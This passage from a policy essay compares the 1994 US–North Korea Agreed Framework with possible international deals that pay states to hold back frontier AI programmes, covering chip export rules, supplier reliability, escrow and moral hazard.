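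The second American election to damage the bargain came just as relations were improving. In October 2000 North Korea's second-ranking official visited the White House, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright met Kim Jong Il, the country's leader since 1994, in Pyongyang a couple of weeks later. Hecker thinks these meetings seemed to put the nuclear dispute on a path to resolution. When George W. Bush took office three months later, North Korea was waiting for the next American step but met firm opposition.

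The payments continued at first under the new president. The change of president mattered in October 2002, when an administration that already disliked the agreement had to decide how to respond to the evidence of enrichment.

By the end of 2005 KEDO's funders had contributed about $2.5 billion.

| Funder | Contribution, 1995–2005 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,455 | 57.9% |
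| Japan | 498 | 19.8% |
| United States | 405 | 16.1% |
| European Atomic Energy Community | 122 | 4.9% |
| Australia | 14 | 0.6% |
| Others | 18 | 0.7% |

The project could not survive a change in American policy, although the United States had supplied less than a sixth of the money. South Korea and Japan had paid more than three-quarters, but they could not easily have continued alone because the reactors contained American technology that needed American legal approval, and North Korea had made its bargain with the United States. North Korea particularly wanted normal relations with the United States, which no other funder could provide.

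### American chip rules since 2025

A state paid in American chips would depend on export rules that the US government can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Washington made four major changes to its rules for China between April 2025 and November 2026, all under the same president.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit earlier limits | Sales to China stop |
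| July–August 2025 | Allows H20 sales, with 15% of the revenue going to the US Treasury | Beijing advises Chinese companies not to buy |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows sales of the more capable H200 to approved customers | Beijing restricts imports, and very few chips arrive by July |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | Beijing protests, and Nvidia suspends some orders in Southeast Asia |

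Chinese companies were permitted to buy the H200, but few of the chips reached them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

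Part of the obstacle came from Beijing, which restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The policy also protected Chinese chipmakers, so distrust of Washington may not have been the main motive. Still, Chinese buyers already had a reason for caution. Nvidia had made the H20 specifically to comply with Washington's rules, but Washington blocked it in April, then released it in July.

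The curbs of November 2026 went beyond banning shipments. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, so a foreign data centre needs American permission if it starts using them for such customers.

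Stan reports that the rule still allowed Chinese companies to rent capacity in data centres inside the United States and to use foreign computing power for content recommendation. But the rule threatened an important source of supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas rental by the end of 2027.

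The government also changed its view of its own powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority, then issued the rule before the bill became law. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as evidence of a split inside the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

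A recipient of chips would therefore need to worry about the next president and also about one agency undoing another's promise. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump was meeting Xi in Shenzhen that day, and the public comment period had two months left.

Domestic politics helped the rule along, as it had helped the opponents of the Agreed Framework. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the curbs followed the Republican defeat in the midterm elections, when calls in Washington for tougher measures on China were growing. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also counted Washington's shifting politics among the threats to the US-China truce.

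The new rules hurt countries that were not their target. Malaysia, one of the five countries whose chip imports now need a licence, had drawn billions of dollars of investment in data centres. American officials chose these countries because they think chips sent there are too likely to end up in Chinese hands. A government in Malaysia's position could keep every promise to Washington and still lose access to chips because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

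China was better placed to respond. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It could have restored the ban by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options". Most states that might accept chips in return for AI restraint do not control anything the United States needs as badly as these materials.

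### When a private company stops supplying

A supplier can stop sales that its government has approved, as Nvidia did with China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then announced it was no longer shipping them. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the decision or say whether it was final. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised how far national security was changing the company's market. Chinese import limits, pressure from Congress or Nvidia's own caution could each have played a part.

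A week later Nvidia suspended some orders from data-centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The new rule allowed these sales with a licence. Investing News Network reports that one person familiar with the matter called the suspension a stopgap until the administration clarified how companies could obtain licences. American-owned operators appeared to be exempt. A buyer whose order was on hold had no chips, just as under a ban, but its government could not have solved the problem by persuading Washington to allow more sales in principle.

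Changes in company leadership add another risk. Jensen Huang, one of the strongest American supporters of selling advanced chips to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Kress announced the halt in shipments while he was out, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. A government that had accepted chips as payment would have had to guess from a boardroom crisis whether its next delivery would come.

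Access to models depends on companies in the same way. Users outside the United States had no say when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, or when it later lifted the restriction. A developer can also withdraw a model over a safety problem, and a payer that wants AI restraint could hardly object. A sensible contract would therefore promise a service of a certain quality instead of a named model, and require the payer to provide a substitute during any suspension.

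The Korean project also relied on private suppliers. Aoki notes that companies making reactor components worried about liability for an accident in a country with no liability regime. Governments can usually forbid a sale more easily than they can force a company to make one. A payer that promises goods from private companies should therefore sign the supply contracts before the recipient's restraint begins, and commit to paying cash if the supplier withdraws.

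### Two suppliers instead of one

A recipient can protect itself by using two suppliers, either of which could meet its needs. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other, and the recipient replaces a failed supplier before the next year begins. The chance that both fail in the same year is then 1 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding a complete cut-off rises from 35 per cent with one supplier to 90 per cent with two. Much of this gain depends on replacement, without which the chance of still having a supplier after ten years would be only 58 per cent.

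The result changes quickly if some events stop both suppliers at once. In the third and fourth rows of the table, each supplier's total chance of failing is still 0.1 a year, but part of that chance comes from a shared cause. The last row shows the opposite arrangement, in which the benefit stops if any payer stops.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the benefit in a year | Chance of ten years without losing it |
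|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 35% |
| Two independent suppliers, either sufficient | 1% | 90% |
| Two suppliers, 2% chance of a shared failure | 2.7% | 76% |
| Two suppliers, 5% chance of a shared failure | 5.3% | 58% |
| Three independent payers, all necessary | 27% | 4% |

When one supplier stops for political reasons, others are likely to stop too. Nvidia and AMD are separate companies, but both need licences from the same department. A cloud provider in Malaysia is not a fully independent third source, because Washington can restrict what it does with American chips. Allied governments also tend to act together, especially when they share intelligence and suspicions about the recipient. An accusation of cheating, true or false, could lead every supplier to stop in the same week.

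North Korea experienced a shared failure of this kind around 1990. It had long relied on both the Soviet Union and China, but having two patrons did little to protect it, because South Korea's growing wealth gave both the same reason to improve relations with the South. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990, and China did so in 1992.

An American and a Chinese supplier would be much less likely to fail for the same reason. Their rivalry might even lead one to step in when the other withdrew. But a recipient caught breaking its promise could also turn to the other supplier, which would weaken the bargain for the payer. The United States and China could avoid this by agreeing in advance that both would stop supplying a state if a named inspectorate found a violation, and that neither would stop for any other reason. This would bring back some risk of both suppliers stopping at once,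 but only after a formal finding against the recipient.

### Ways to bind the payer

In escrow, the payer deposits the benefit with a third party, which releases it when the recipient meets agreed conditions. Escrow would have suited KEDO's fuel oil. At the average price KEDO paid up to mid-1999, all the oil due over the eight years of the freeze would have cost about $430 million, less than a tenth of the estimated price of the reactors. With that sum in escrow, deliveries would not have depended on annual votes in Congress.

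KEDO had only a weaker substitute. Japan funded an account that KEDO could draw on to pay for oil, on condition that KEDO replenish it as soon as possible. The account could cover oil payments while KEDO waited for a contribution, but it could not replace one that never came. Aoki writes that shipments still ran late.

Escrow would not have settled the dispute of 2002, because someone would still have had to decide whether North Korea was complying. If the contract had made the oil depend only on the five plants staying frozen, the escrow agent would have paid for December's shipment. If the oil had depended on every nuclear commitment in the Framework, the agent would have had to judge the American intelligence on enrichment. Negotiators would need to settle such questions beforehand, which might make the agreement harder to reach.

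In a deal for AI restraint, money is the easiest benefit to place in escrow. Chips would lose value in escrow, and even in a neutral country's data centre they may remain subject to American rules, as the November curbs showed. Model weights could go to a trusted custodian, who would release them to the recipient if the payer ended the service without cause. That would discourage the payer from doing so, but it would give thieves another place to steal the weights. Since a release would be permanent, this remedy suits only models that the payer could tolerate the recipient owning.

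Prepayment is a simpler way to protect the recipient, but it leaves the payer with less influence. A moderate version would keep the recipient one period ahead, for example with a year of prepaid computing time or a cash reserve. The reserve should last about as long as the recipient would need to find another supplier or restart its own programme. North Korea's oil stock of June 1999, enough for about 80 days, was a small reserve of this kind. A much larger reserve would let a recipient break its promise and still benefit for years.

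Treaty ratification would test the payer's political support before the recipient gave anything up. In the United States it would not remove the risk, because Congress would normally still have to appropriate the money and a president can withdraw from a treaty, as Bush did in 2002 from the 30-year-old Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow. Requiring ratification can also prevent a useful deal. If Clinton had waited for 67 Senate votes, he would probably have had no agreement, and North Korea would have continued to make plutonium. An ordinary law that needs only simple majorities and provides several years of funding would be a reasonable compromise. A promise of chips would also be safer in a statute than in an agency rule.

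Pooled funds spread the cost and can help each government justify its share. Clinton's officials told Congress that South Korea and Japan were paying most of the bill, and Japan's foreign ministry cited other countries' participation in defending its contribution. Aoki concludes that the project would not have been financially feasible without several payers.

Those payers also brought their own concerns. At one point, Japan hesitated to approve more construction money because an American industry body wanted the project to meet US standards for concrete anchors. Tokyo had no objection to the anchors in North Korea but feared a precedent for its own building rules. South Korea, which was paying the most, wanted fewer countries making decisions, while the United States had to offer the Europeans a seat to get their money. The contributions South Korea and Japan had promised still fell nearly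 $400 million short of the reactors' estimated cost.

KEDO had many funders, but several were individually indispensable, as in the last row of the table. A pool for AI restraint would be more dependable if its members paid in several years ahead and a majority decided on each release of funds, so that an election in one country could not stop the payments. This would work for cash or for compute bought from several countries. It would work less well for access to a frontier model, because the government that controls the developer could still block the service after the other members had paid.

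## Payments that reward a threat

Paying a state to give up a dangerous programme can make the problem worse, even if the payer keeps its word. Critics of the 1994 agreement called it a reward for blackmail, because North Korea had threatened to make plutonium for bombs and was promised reactors and oil. Other governments could see this, and if a more alarming programme brings a larger payment, they have a reason to start one or speed up their own. Economists call this incentive moral hazard. A fund that paid states to hold back from frontier AI could therefore lead to more frontier AI programmes.

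The argument depends on whether North Korea made its threat in order to be paid, whether other states copied it, and whether refusing to pay would have been better. Most of the evidence comes from the 19 months before the deal.

### From the withdrawal notice to the deal

Washington had made concessions before the crisis. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear weapons from foreign bases, which met a North Korean condition for accepting inspection. In January 1992 the United States and South Korea cancelled that year's joint military exercise, and North Korea signed its safeguards agreement the same month.

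The arrangement lasted a year, according to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018). In early 1993 the allies announced that the exercise would go ahead, and the IAEA gave North Korea a month to open its suspected waste sites or face referral to the UN Security Council. On 12 March North Korea gave 90 days' notice that it would leave the NPT. China signalled that it would not support sanctions, fearing that they might bring down the regime and send refugees across the border. The United States offered talks instead. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and that summer the United States agreed to help it obtain light-water reactors if it cooperated with inspectors.

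By the end of 1993 North Korea was delaying inspections again and asking for a broader settlement. In March 1994 it let inspectors in but kept them out of parts of the reprocessing plant. The United States cancelled the next round of talks, reinstated the military exercise it had just suspended and sent Patriot air-defence missiles to South Korea. Defense Secretary William Perry said publicly that a military strike was possible if diplomacy and sanctions failed.

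North Korea then unloaded the fuel from its reactor. In June the United States proposed an arms embargo at the United Nations. The Pentagon considered sending about 10,000 more troops and had plans to destroy Yongbyon with stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. Both Koreas prepared for war. Carter's visit that month stopped the escalation. He and Kim Il Sung outlined a bargain in which North Korea would admit inspectors, leave the reactor unfuelled and stop reprocessing, and the United States would hold high-level talks. Kim died on 8 July, and his son Kim Jong Il completed the deal in October.

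These events only partly fit the charge of blackmail. The American offers grew, from a cancelled exercise in 1992 to help with reactors in 1993 and the full package in 1994. But the United States responded to North Korea's most alarming steps, blocking the inspectors and unloading the fuel, by deploying missiles, proposing sanctions and planning strikes. It agreed to the full package only after Kim had offered to stop. The package also secured more than the earlier concessions had, because it stopped North Korea from reprocessing fuel, which the NPT would have allowed under inspection.

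### Critics and defenders of the deal

Republicans in Congress denounced the agreement as appeasement. Six months after the signing, the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* urged Washington to make no further concessions, since North Korea now had a great deal to lose. The critics' best argument, which concerned both fairness and incentives, was that North Korea had already promised in 1985 not to build nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers nothing comparable to members that keep that promise.

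Some of the deal's negotiators accept part of this reasoning. In the Nautilus Institute's *Lessons From The Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci warn that North Korea, if offered only rewards, will conclude that the other side is more desperate for a deal and raise its demands. They recommend combining rewards with penalties.

Defenders reply that North Korea gave up the means of making its threat. History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?* compares a man who demands your wallet while holding a baseball bat with one who hands you the bat. The comparison fits the freeze, which came before most of the benefits, but it overstates what North Korea gave up afterward. The plants and the unloaded fuel stayed in North Korea, which put them back to use in 2003.

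The Foreign Service Journal (2007) carried a different defence, that North Korea was playing tit for tat, cooperating when Washington did and retaliating when it did not. The main evidence is that North Korea stopped reprocessing in the autumn of 1991, three years before the deal, and did not resume until 2003. IAEA samples suggested another run in early 1992, but a long pause followed either way. The pause shows that North Korea was not rushing to build as many bombs as it could, but it does not settle the charge of blackmail, because a state hoping to be paid for restraint would also have held back.

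### Whether North Korea threatened in order to be paid

The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in detail that it did in *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015). He begins with the loss of Soviet support. In 1988 the Soviet Union exported $1.9 billion of goods to North Korea and imported only $0.9 billion. When Moscow began demanding hard currency in 1991, North Korea's energy imports fell to a quarter of their 1990 level. The regime needed fuel for the army and foreign goods for the elite, and China would not make up the shortfall. The United States could easily afford to, and could bring in South Korea and Japan. By then North Korea had nearly finished a reprocessing plant that worried Washington.

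North Korea's treatment of the IAEA's equipment supports this reading. It refused to explain its past plutonium production but left the agency's cameras and seals in place, which allowed the agency to check whether fuel was going to the reprocessing plant. Volpe argues that this monitoring helped North Korea bargain, because it could take visible steps towards making plutonium without making any.

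But payment does not explain why the programme existed. North Korea asked the Soviet Union and China for help with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and Kim Il Sung ordered the Yongbyon reactor by the end of the 1970s, long before anyone offered to pay him to stop it. Miller and Narang think security was the main motive. Volpe agrees that no country masters such costly technology just to collect bargaining chips, and he thinks North Korea was also stalling while it improved its ability to build weapons.

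North Korea's preference for reactors over coal plants may also have had a political purpose. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that conventional power stations would have committed the West to much less, because they were cheaper and quicker to build. On this view, the reactors were a costly sign that Washington meant to normalise relations. The hope of payment therefore does much more to explain how North Korea used its nuclear programme after 1991 than why it built one.

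### Whether other states copied it

States were bargaining with unfinished nuclear programmes long before 1994, so a government that tried the tactic later did not need North Korea's example. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Volpe describes how Italy used the prospect of a bomb to seek more military help and Japan used it to recover Okinawa from the United States. South Korea tried to acquire a plutonium capability in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving. In 1975 the CIA predicted that such cases would become more common, and in 1979 State Department officials suspected that Pakistan wanted a bargaining chip.

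The later cases are weak evidence that other states copied North Korea. Libya gave up its enrichment programme in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief, and Iran opened negotiations after its secret facilities were exposed. Volpe notes that both had preferred to work in secret and turned to bargaining under pressure. Saudi Arabia came closer to a deliberate threat in 2015, when it promised to match Iran's enrichment capability while seeking a defence treaty and weapons from Washington. But it pointed to Iran's programme, not North Korea's.

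North Korea's own later conduct is the clearest case of a state imitating its reactor bargain. North Korea tried to bargain with its missiles in the late 1990s, and in 1999 it agreed to suspend tests in exchange for an easing of sanctions. After leaving the NPT, it threatened to test a bomb or export nuclear material unless it received further benefits. Volpe counts both campaigns as largely unsuccessful, so the first payment may have encouraged new threats without making them profitable.

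A government that copied North Korea's blackmail would not announce it, so the lack of a clear case proves little. But a government studying North Korea would have seen the risks. Defectors said that Kim Jong Il, who then headed the armed forces, spent much of March 1993 in a military bunker. Such a government would also have found many failures elsewhere. Volpe (2023) writes in *Leveraging Latency* that threatening to acquire nuclear weapons won concessions for some states but failed for many others.

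### What refusing to pay would have cost

Washington could have refused to pay and instead sought sanctions, launched a strike or accepted the programme. China was an obstacle to sanctions. A strike could have destroyed Yongbyon, but Seoul lies about 40 kilometres from the border, and North Korea had placed roughly 65 per cent of its units and up to 80 per cent of its firepower within 100 kilometres of that border. If Washington had done nothing, North Korea could have reprocessed the fuel it had just unloaded and finished its larger reactors.

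The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defends the deal, arguing that it restrained a state very close to a bomb for almost a decade and that diplomacy was far preferable to military action. Paying several imitators the expected cost of the reactors and oil would still have been cheaper than a war that reached Seoul.

The choice between paying and doing nothing is closer. The United States still ended up living with a nuclear-armed North Korea, so its payments bought a delay and a smaller arsenal. Critics can reasonably argue that this was not worth encouraging other states to make similar threats. But they would need to show that refusing to pay in 1994 would have deterred another state, and there is too little evidence of states copying North Korea to show that.

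### When threats earn the most

Volpe's theory explains why a bigger threat does not always bring a bigger payment. A state that bargains with an unfinished programme has to convince the payer that it will build the bomb if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets paid. As the programme advances, the threat becomes easier to believe, but so does the possibility that the state will break its promise to stop. He finds that states bargain best when they first become able to produce plutonium or enriched uranium.

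As a simple illustration, the payer's two beliefs can be combined by multiplying the chance it gives to the threat being real by the chance it gives to the promise being kept. At an early stage these might be 0.2 and 0.9, for a product of 0.18. When the state can first make bomb material, they might be 0.7 and 0.7, for a product of 0.49. Close to a finished bomb, they might be 0.95 and 0.2, for a product of 0.19. A state that understood this would hurry to the middle stage and wait there. North Korea's position in 1994 fits the pattern, and so does its reluctance to disable its programme in 2007, when it already had bombs.

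Formal models disagree about whether a state has to start a programme to be paid. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), William Spaniel models repeated bargaining between a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would lose power if it did. The state does not build if the rival credibly threatens preventive war or if building is too expensive. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions in proportion to what the programme would be worth, and the state accepts. The deal lasts because the state would start building if the concessions stopped, and both sides would lose the savings from avoiding that expense. In this model, a state that is able to build can be paid without starting a programme.

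The incentives are worse in a theory of nonproliferation deals by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018). They find that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. It is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. But the late deal must be more generous, so a state that expects it will refuse the early one and keep building. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

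This is a more precise form of the blackmail objection. It does not require anyone to copy North Korea, only that a state expect its own price to rise. Waiting is dangerous, however. In an earlier model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the rival watches the programme and attacks when a bomb seems imminent, so a state is most likely to be attacked when it could hope for the best offer.

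### Who could threaten with AI

If states expect to be paid well for slowing down their AI programmes, they may speed them up first to have more to bargain with. How serious this problem is depends on which states could credibly threaten to develop frontier AI.

North Korea could do so partly because no supplier could stop it. The Yongbyon reactor needed no imported fuel, and Miller and Narang note that North Korea copied British and Belgian designs from published information. Most states that might threaten to develop frontier AI would need imported chips. If a country that relied on American chips demanded payment from Washington for not training a frontier model, Washington could refuse the next export licence, a much easier way to resist the demand than any it had in 1994.

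Many other threats are not credible, because training costs too much for most governments ever to fund a frontier programme. Spaniel's result for expensive programmes implies that these governments would hold back without being paid.

A middle power might do better by threatening to change sides. Kim Il Sung did this long before he had a reactor to bargain with. According to Volpe, Moscow rejected his request for free military aid in 1962 but granted a larger one a few years later, when it was competing with Beijing for his support. A country that both Washington and Beijing wanted as a partner could warn either one that it would host the other's training runs or adopt its chips. This would cost far less than a frontier programme, and an export ban might only push the country towards the rival.

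China's threat is the most credible, since it has frontier companies and its own chip designers, but it would also find it hardest to make a believable promise. Inspectors could check that a data centre was idle, but they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of a trained model's weights. If Volpe's theory carries over to AI, the best time for a deal is after a state has assembled the chips and staff for a frontier training run and before it has trained the model.

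### An example with five states

Suppose five states could each start a frontier programme at a cost of 30. None wants one for its own sake, but a state that starts has a 0.4 chance of being offered 100 to stop. Starting brings an expected payment of 0.4 × 100 = 40 and an expected net gain of 10, so all five start. The payer expects to spend 5 × 40 = 200. On average it pays two states, and the other three each spend 30 and receive nothing.

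If the payer instead gives each state 40 whether or not it has a programme, it still spends 200. But a state that starts a programme loses 30 and receives nothing extra, so the payments no longer give it a reason to start one.

The payer can also get the same result for less. Starting brings a net gain of only 10, so a reward of 11 for staying out would be enough, even if the payer kept buying out four in ten of the states that started. The payer could instead make buy-outs rarer, since starting stops being profitable when the chance of payment falls below 30/100, or 0.3.

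| Rule | Net gain from starting instead of staying out | Programmes started | Payer's expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-outs of 100, with a 0.4 chance | 10 | 5 | 200 |
| 40 for every state, with no buy-outs | −30 | 0 | 200 |
| 11 for each state that stays out; buy-outs continue | −1 | 0 | 55 |
| A cut-off date lowers the chance of a buy-out to 0.2 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| A penalty of 20 for starting; buy-outs continue | −10 | 0 | 0 |

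The results depend on what a programme costs the state that starts it. A data centre, unlike a reprocessing plant, has many civilian uses. If a programme that cost 30 left the state with a data centre worth 20, the net cost of the threat would be 10, and a 0.1 chance of payment would cover it. The cut-off in the table would then fail, because starting would still bring an expected gain of 10.

The scheme also fails for a state with motives of its own. Suppose one of the five fears a neighbour and values a working programme at 90. After paying the 30 it would gain 60, so none of the rules in the table would keep it from starting. If it received 40 unconditionally, it would take the money and build. Stopping it would take a payment of more than 60, made only while it had no programme. Offering 60 to all five would cost 300. Offering 60 to that state and 40 to the others would cost only 220,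 but the others would then have a reason to pretend to be afraid too.

### Rules for deciding who gets paid

A flat payment works best when states cannot increase it by becoming more dangerous. It could depend on population or income, for example, rather than on chips or planned data centres. But many countries could then claim it. If 50 qualified in the example, payments of 40 each would cost 2,000, and most of that would go to states that could never have started. Restricting the payment to capable states would save money but encourage those just below the line to build enough to cross it.

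States cannot qualify for payment by starting a new programme if the cut-off date has already passed. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it opened for signature in 1968, too late for any other state to qualify. An AI agreement could similarly limit buy-outs to programmes that existed before negotiations began.

A payer may not keep to its own cut-off date, because a programme started after it would be just as dangerous as an older one, and paying might again look better than the alternatives. The United States faced this choice in 1994, when it rewarded North Korea, which was already violating its safeguards agreement. A cut-off is therefore most believable when the payer has a tolerable alternative to paying, such as withholding chips.

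Rewards for states that never started are cheaper than flat payments, and they address the complaint that only troublemakers get paid. The payer should spread them over time, which is easy with model access or rented computing time. Someone would also have to define a frontier programme and check that none existed. Inspection would expose bluffs, but it would not stop a state with a real programme from demanding money. Benson and Wen (2012) formally compared nuclear programmes with and without inspections and found that secrecy gives a state no benefits from extortion that it could not also get under inspection.

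Penalties cost the state imposing them little if they work, but they need cooperation among suppliers. Coe and Vaynman argue that the nuclear regime has depended on most states accepting a bargain voluntarily while the superpowers jointly coerced the few that would not. The superpowers lacked the resources to coerce every state. Cooperation was missing in 1993 and 1994 because China resisted sanctions on North Korea. A penalty for starting a frontier AI programme would have the same weakness if China supplied chips to a state that the United States had cut off, or if the United States supplied a state that China had cut off.

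Penalties can also backfire. A policy meant to discourage one state from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage another, according to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017), a summary of earlier work by Bas and Coe. Punishing every large data centre as a threat could lead a government with peaceful plans to make its own chips. The penalty should therefore apply to specified conduct, such as an unlicensed training run above the agreed size, and end when that conduct stops.

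## Security motives that payments leave in place

North Korea faced American and South Korean forces throughout the bargaining, and neither reactors nor fuel oil made it safer from them. Likewise, if a government wants frontier AI partly to protect itself, money or electricity will not remove the danger it fears, and holding back may even increase that danger if the payer keeps advancing. The government would then have good reason to accept the payment and quietly look for another way to get the technology, so payment alone would probably not restrain it for long.

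This argument does not apply to every recipient. Some governments want AI mainly for growth or prestige, and others have no chance of catching up, so both would lose little security by forgoing it. Some benefits, such as a defence guarantee, also protect the recipient. In North Korea's case, the argument depends first on why it wanted a nuclear programme.

### What North Korea wanted

If the Kim family sought nuclear weapons to stay in power, providing reactors could at most have delayed the weapons programme. If it mainly wanted electricity and normal relations with Washington, generous payments made on time might have ended the programme. Much of the evidence comes from diplomats of North Korea's former allies because the country's own archives are closed.

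Some North Korean officials showed an interest in nuclear weapons as early as 1962. In August of that year, the Soviet ambassador briefed Foreign Minister Pak Song Chol on the idea of a treaty against their spread. According to the record in the Cold War International History Project's *The History of North Korean Attitudes Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2005), Pak complained that the Americans had a large stockpile, while "we are to be forbidden even to think about the manufacture of nuclear weapons". He expected such a treaty to preserve Washington's advantage. A country behind in AI could object to a freeze on the same grounds.

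In October 1963 a North Korean engineer asked a Soviet uranium specialist whether his country could build an atomic bomb. The specialist said North Korea's economy could not cope. The engineer answered that North Korean workers would agree to work unpaid for several years.

*North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, by the historians Szalontai and Radchenko, draws on Hungarian and Russian files to document growing signs in the 1970s that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. In secret talks in 1972, Kim Il Sung suggested to South Korea that the two countries develop them together. In 1976 two North Korean diplomats falsely told Hungarian colleagues that their country already had nuclear-tipped missiles. By 1979 Hungarian diplomats had concluded that North Korea was secretly planning to make nuclear weapons. Its choice of a graphite reactor also suggested this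 aim.

The same files contain plenty of evidence for the energy motive. North Korea had been short of energy since 1958, and its bills rose when Moscow raised oil prices after 1973. Low rainfall in 1975 and 1976 then cut the output of its dams, which provided about half of its generating capacity. In November 1976 it asked Moscow for an extra 200,000 tonnes of oil and 150,000 tonnes of coking coal before the end of the year. It also kept asking for light-water reactors, which would have made it dependent on Soviet fuel. North Korea built the Yongbyon reactor above ground, unlike many of its military plants, and for a long time rarely produced plutonium. Szalontai and Radchenko's study concludes that the leadership wanted a capability with both civil and military uses.

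In 1977 North Korea put the removal of a military threat ahead of getting a reactor, at least for a time. In May it was still pressing Moscow for a nuclear power plant. By September it had dropped the request, probably to avoid irritating the Soviets, because it wanted them to urge President Carter to withdraw American troops from South Korea.

Scholars disagree on how much the archives prove. Kathryn Weathersby, who coordinated the Wilson Center's work on them, told VOA that they contain ample evidence of North Korean attempts to obtain nuclear weapons, but the attempts she described were requests for nuclear technology. Clemens (2010), in *North Korea's Quest for Nuclear Weapons*, more cautiously finds a long-standing interest in the technology and "probably" in weapons. The evidence is limited because foreign diplomats could report only what North Koreans chose to tell them, and some of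 that was bluster meant to create a war scare. The documents also end in 1988, before North Korea lost its Soviet protector, so they cannot show what Kim would have accepted in 1994. Still, they make it very unlikely that energy was his only motive.

South Korea's leader, Park Chung Hee, began a nuclear weapons programme in late 1969, after Washington's weak response to several North Korean attacks made him doubt American protection. According to Szalontai and Radchenko, Seoul eventually gave up its nuclear ambitions in exchange for continued American military assistance. Park was also far more vulnerable to American pressure than Kim was, so the protection alone may not have persuaded him. But it addressed the fear that had led him to start the programme, and reactors could not do that for North Korea.

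### The political promises of 1994

The Agreed Framework addressed North Korea's fears on paper by promising better relations and a formal assurance against American nuclear weapons. The two governments looked for buildings for liaison offices, but they argued over practical matters such as the route for American diplomatic mail, and North Korea dropped the plan in late 1995. From 1997 to 1999, the two Koreas, the United States and China also discussed a peace treaty to replace the 1953 armistice, but they did not agree on one.

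The American security assurance never went beyond joint statements. In June 1993 the two governments endorsed assurances against the threat and use of force, and in October 2000 they added that neither would have hostile intent towards the other. President Clinton considered visiting Pyongyang but never went. The statements did not bind his successor, whose 2002 policies contradicted them. In September 2005 the United States declared that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons, and 13 months later North Korea tested a nuclear device.

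A treaty would have been harder to abandon, but it would not have solved the whole problem. The United States had promised to defend South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An unconditional promise never to use them against the North would have weakened that commitment, while a conditional one would have left Washington to judge whether the conditions still held. North Korea could also see what happened to Libya, which NATO bombed in 2011, eight years after it gave up its nuclear programme. At the time, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament deal as a way of disarming a country before attacking it.

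### Uranium enrichment as a second route

The 1994 freeze stopped plutonium production at five known plants. Uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, requires neither a reactor nor reprocessing and is usually done by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. An operating reactor gives off heat, and a reprocessing plant releases gases that instruments can detect at a distance. A centrifuge hall is much easier to hide because it can fit inside an ordinary building and uses fairly little electricity.

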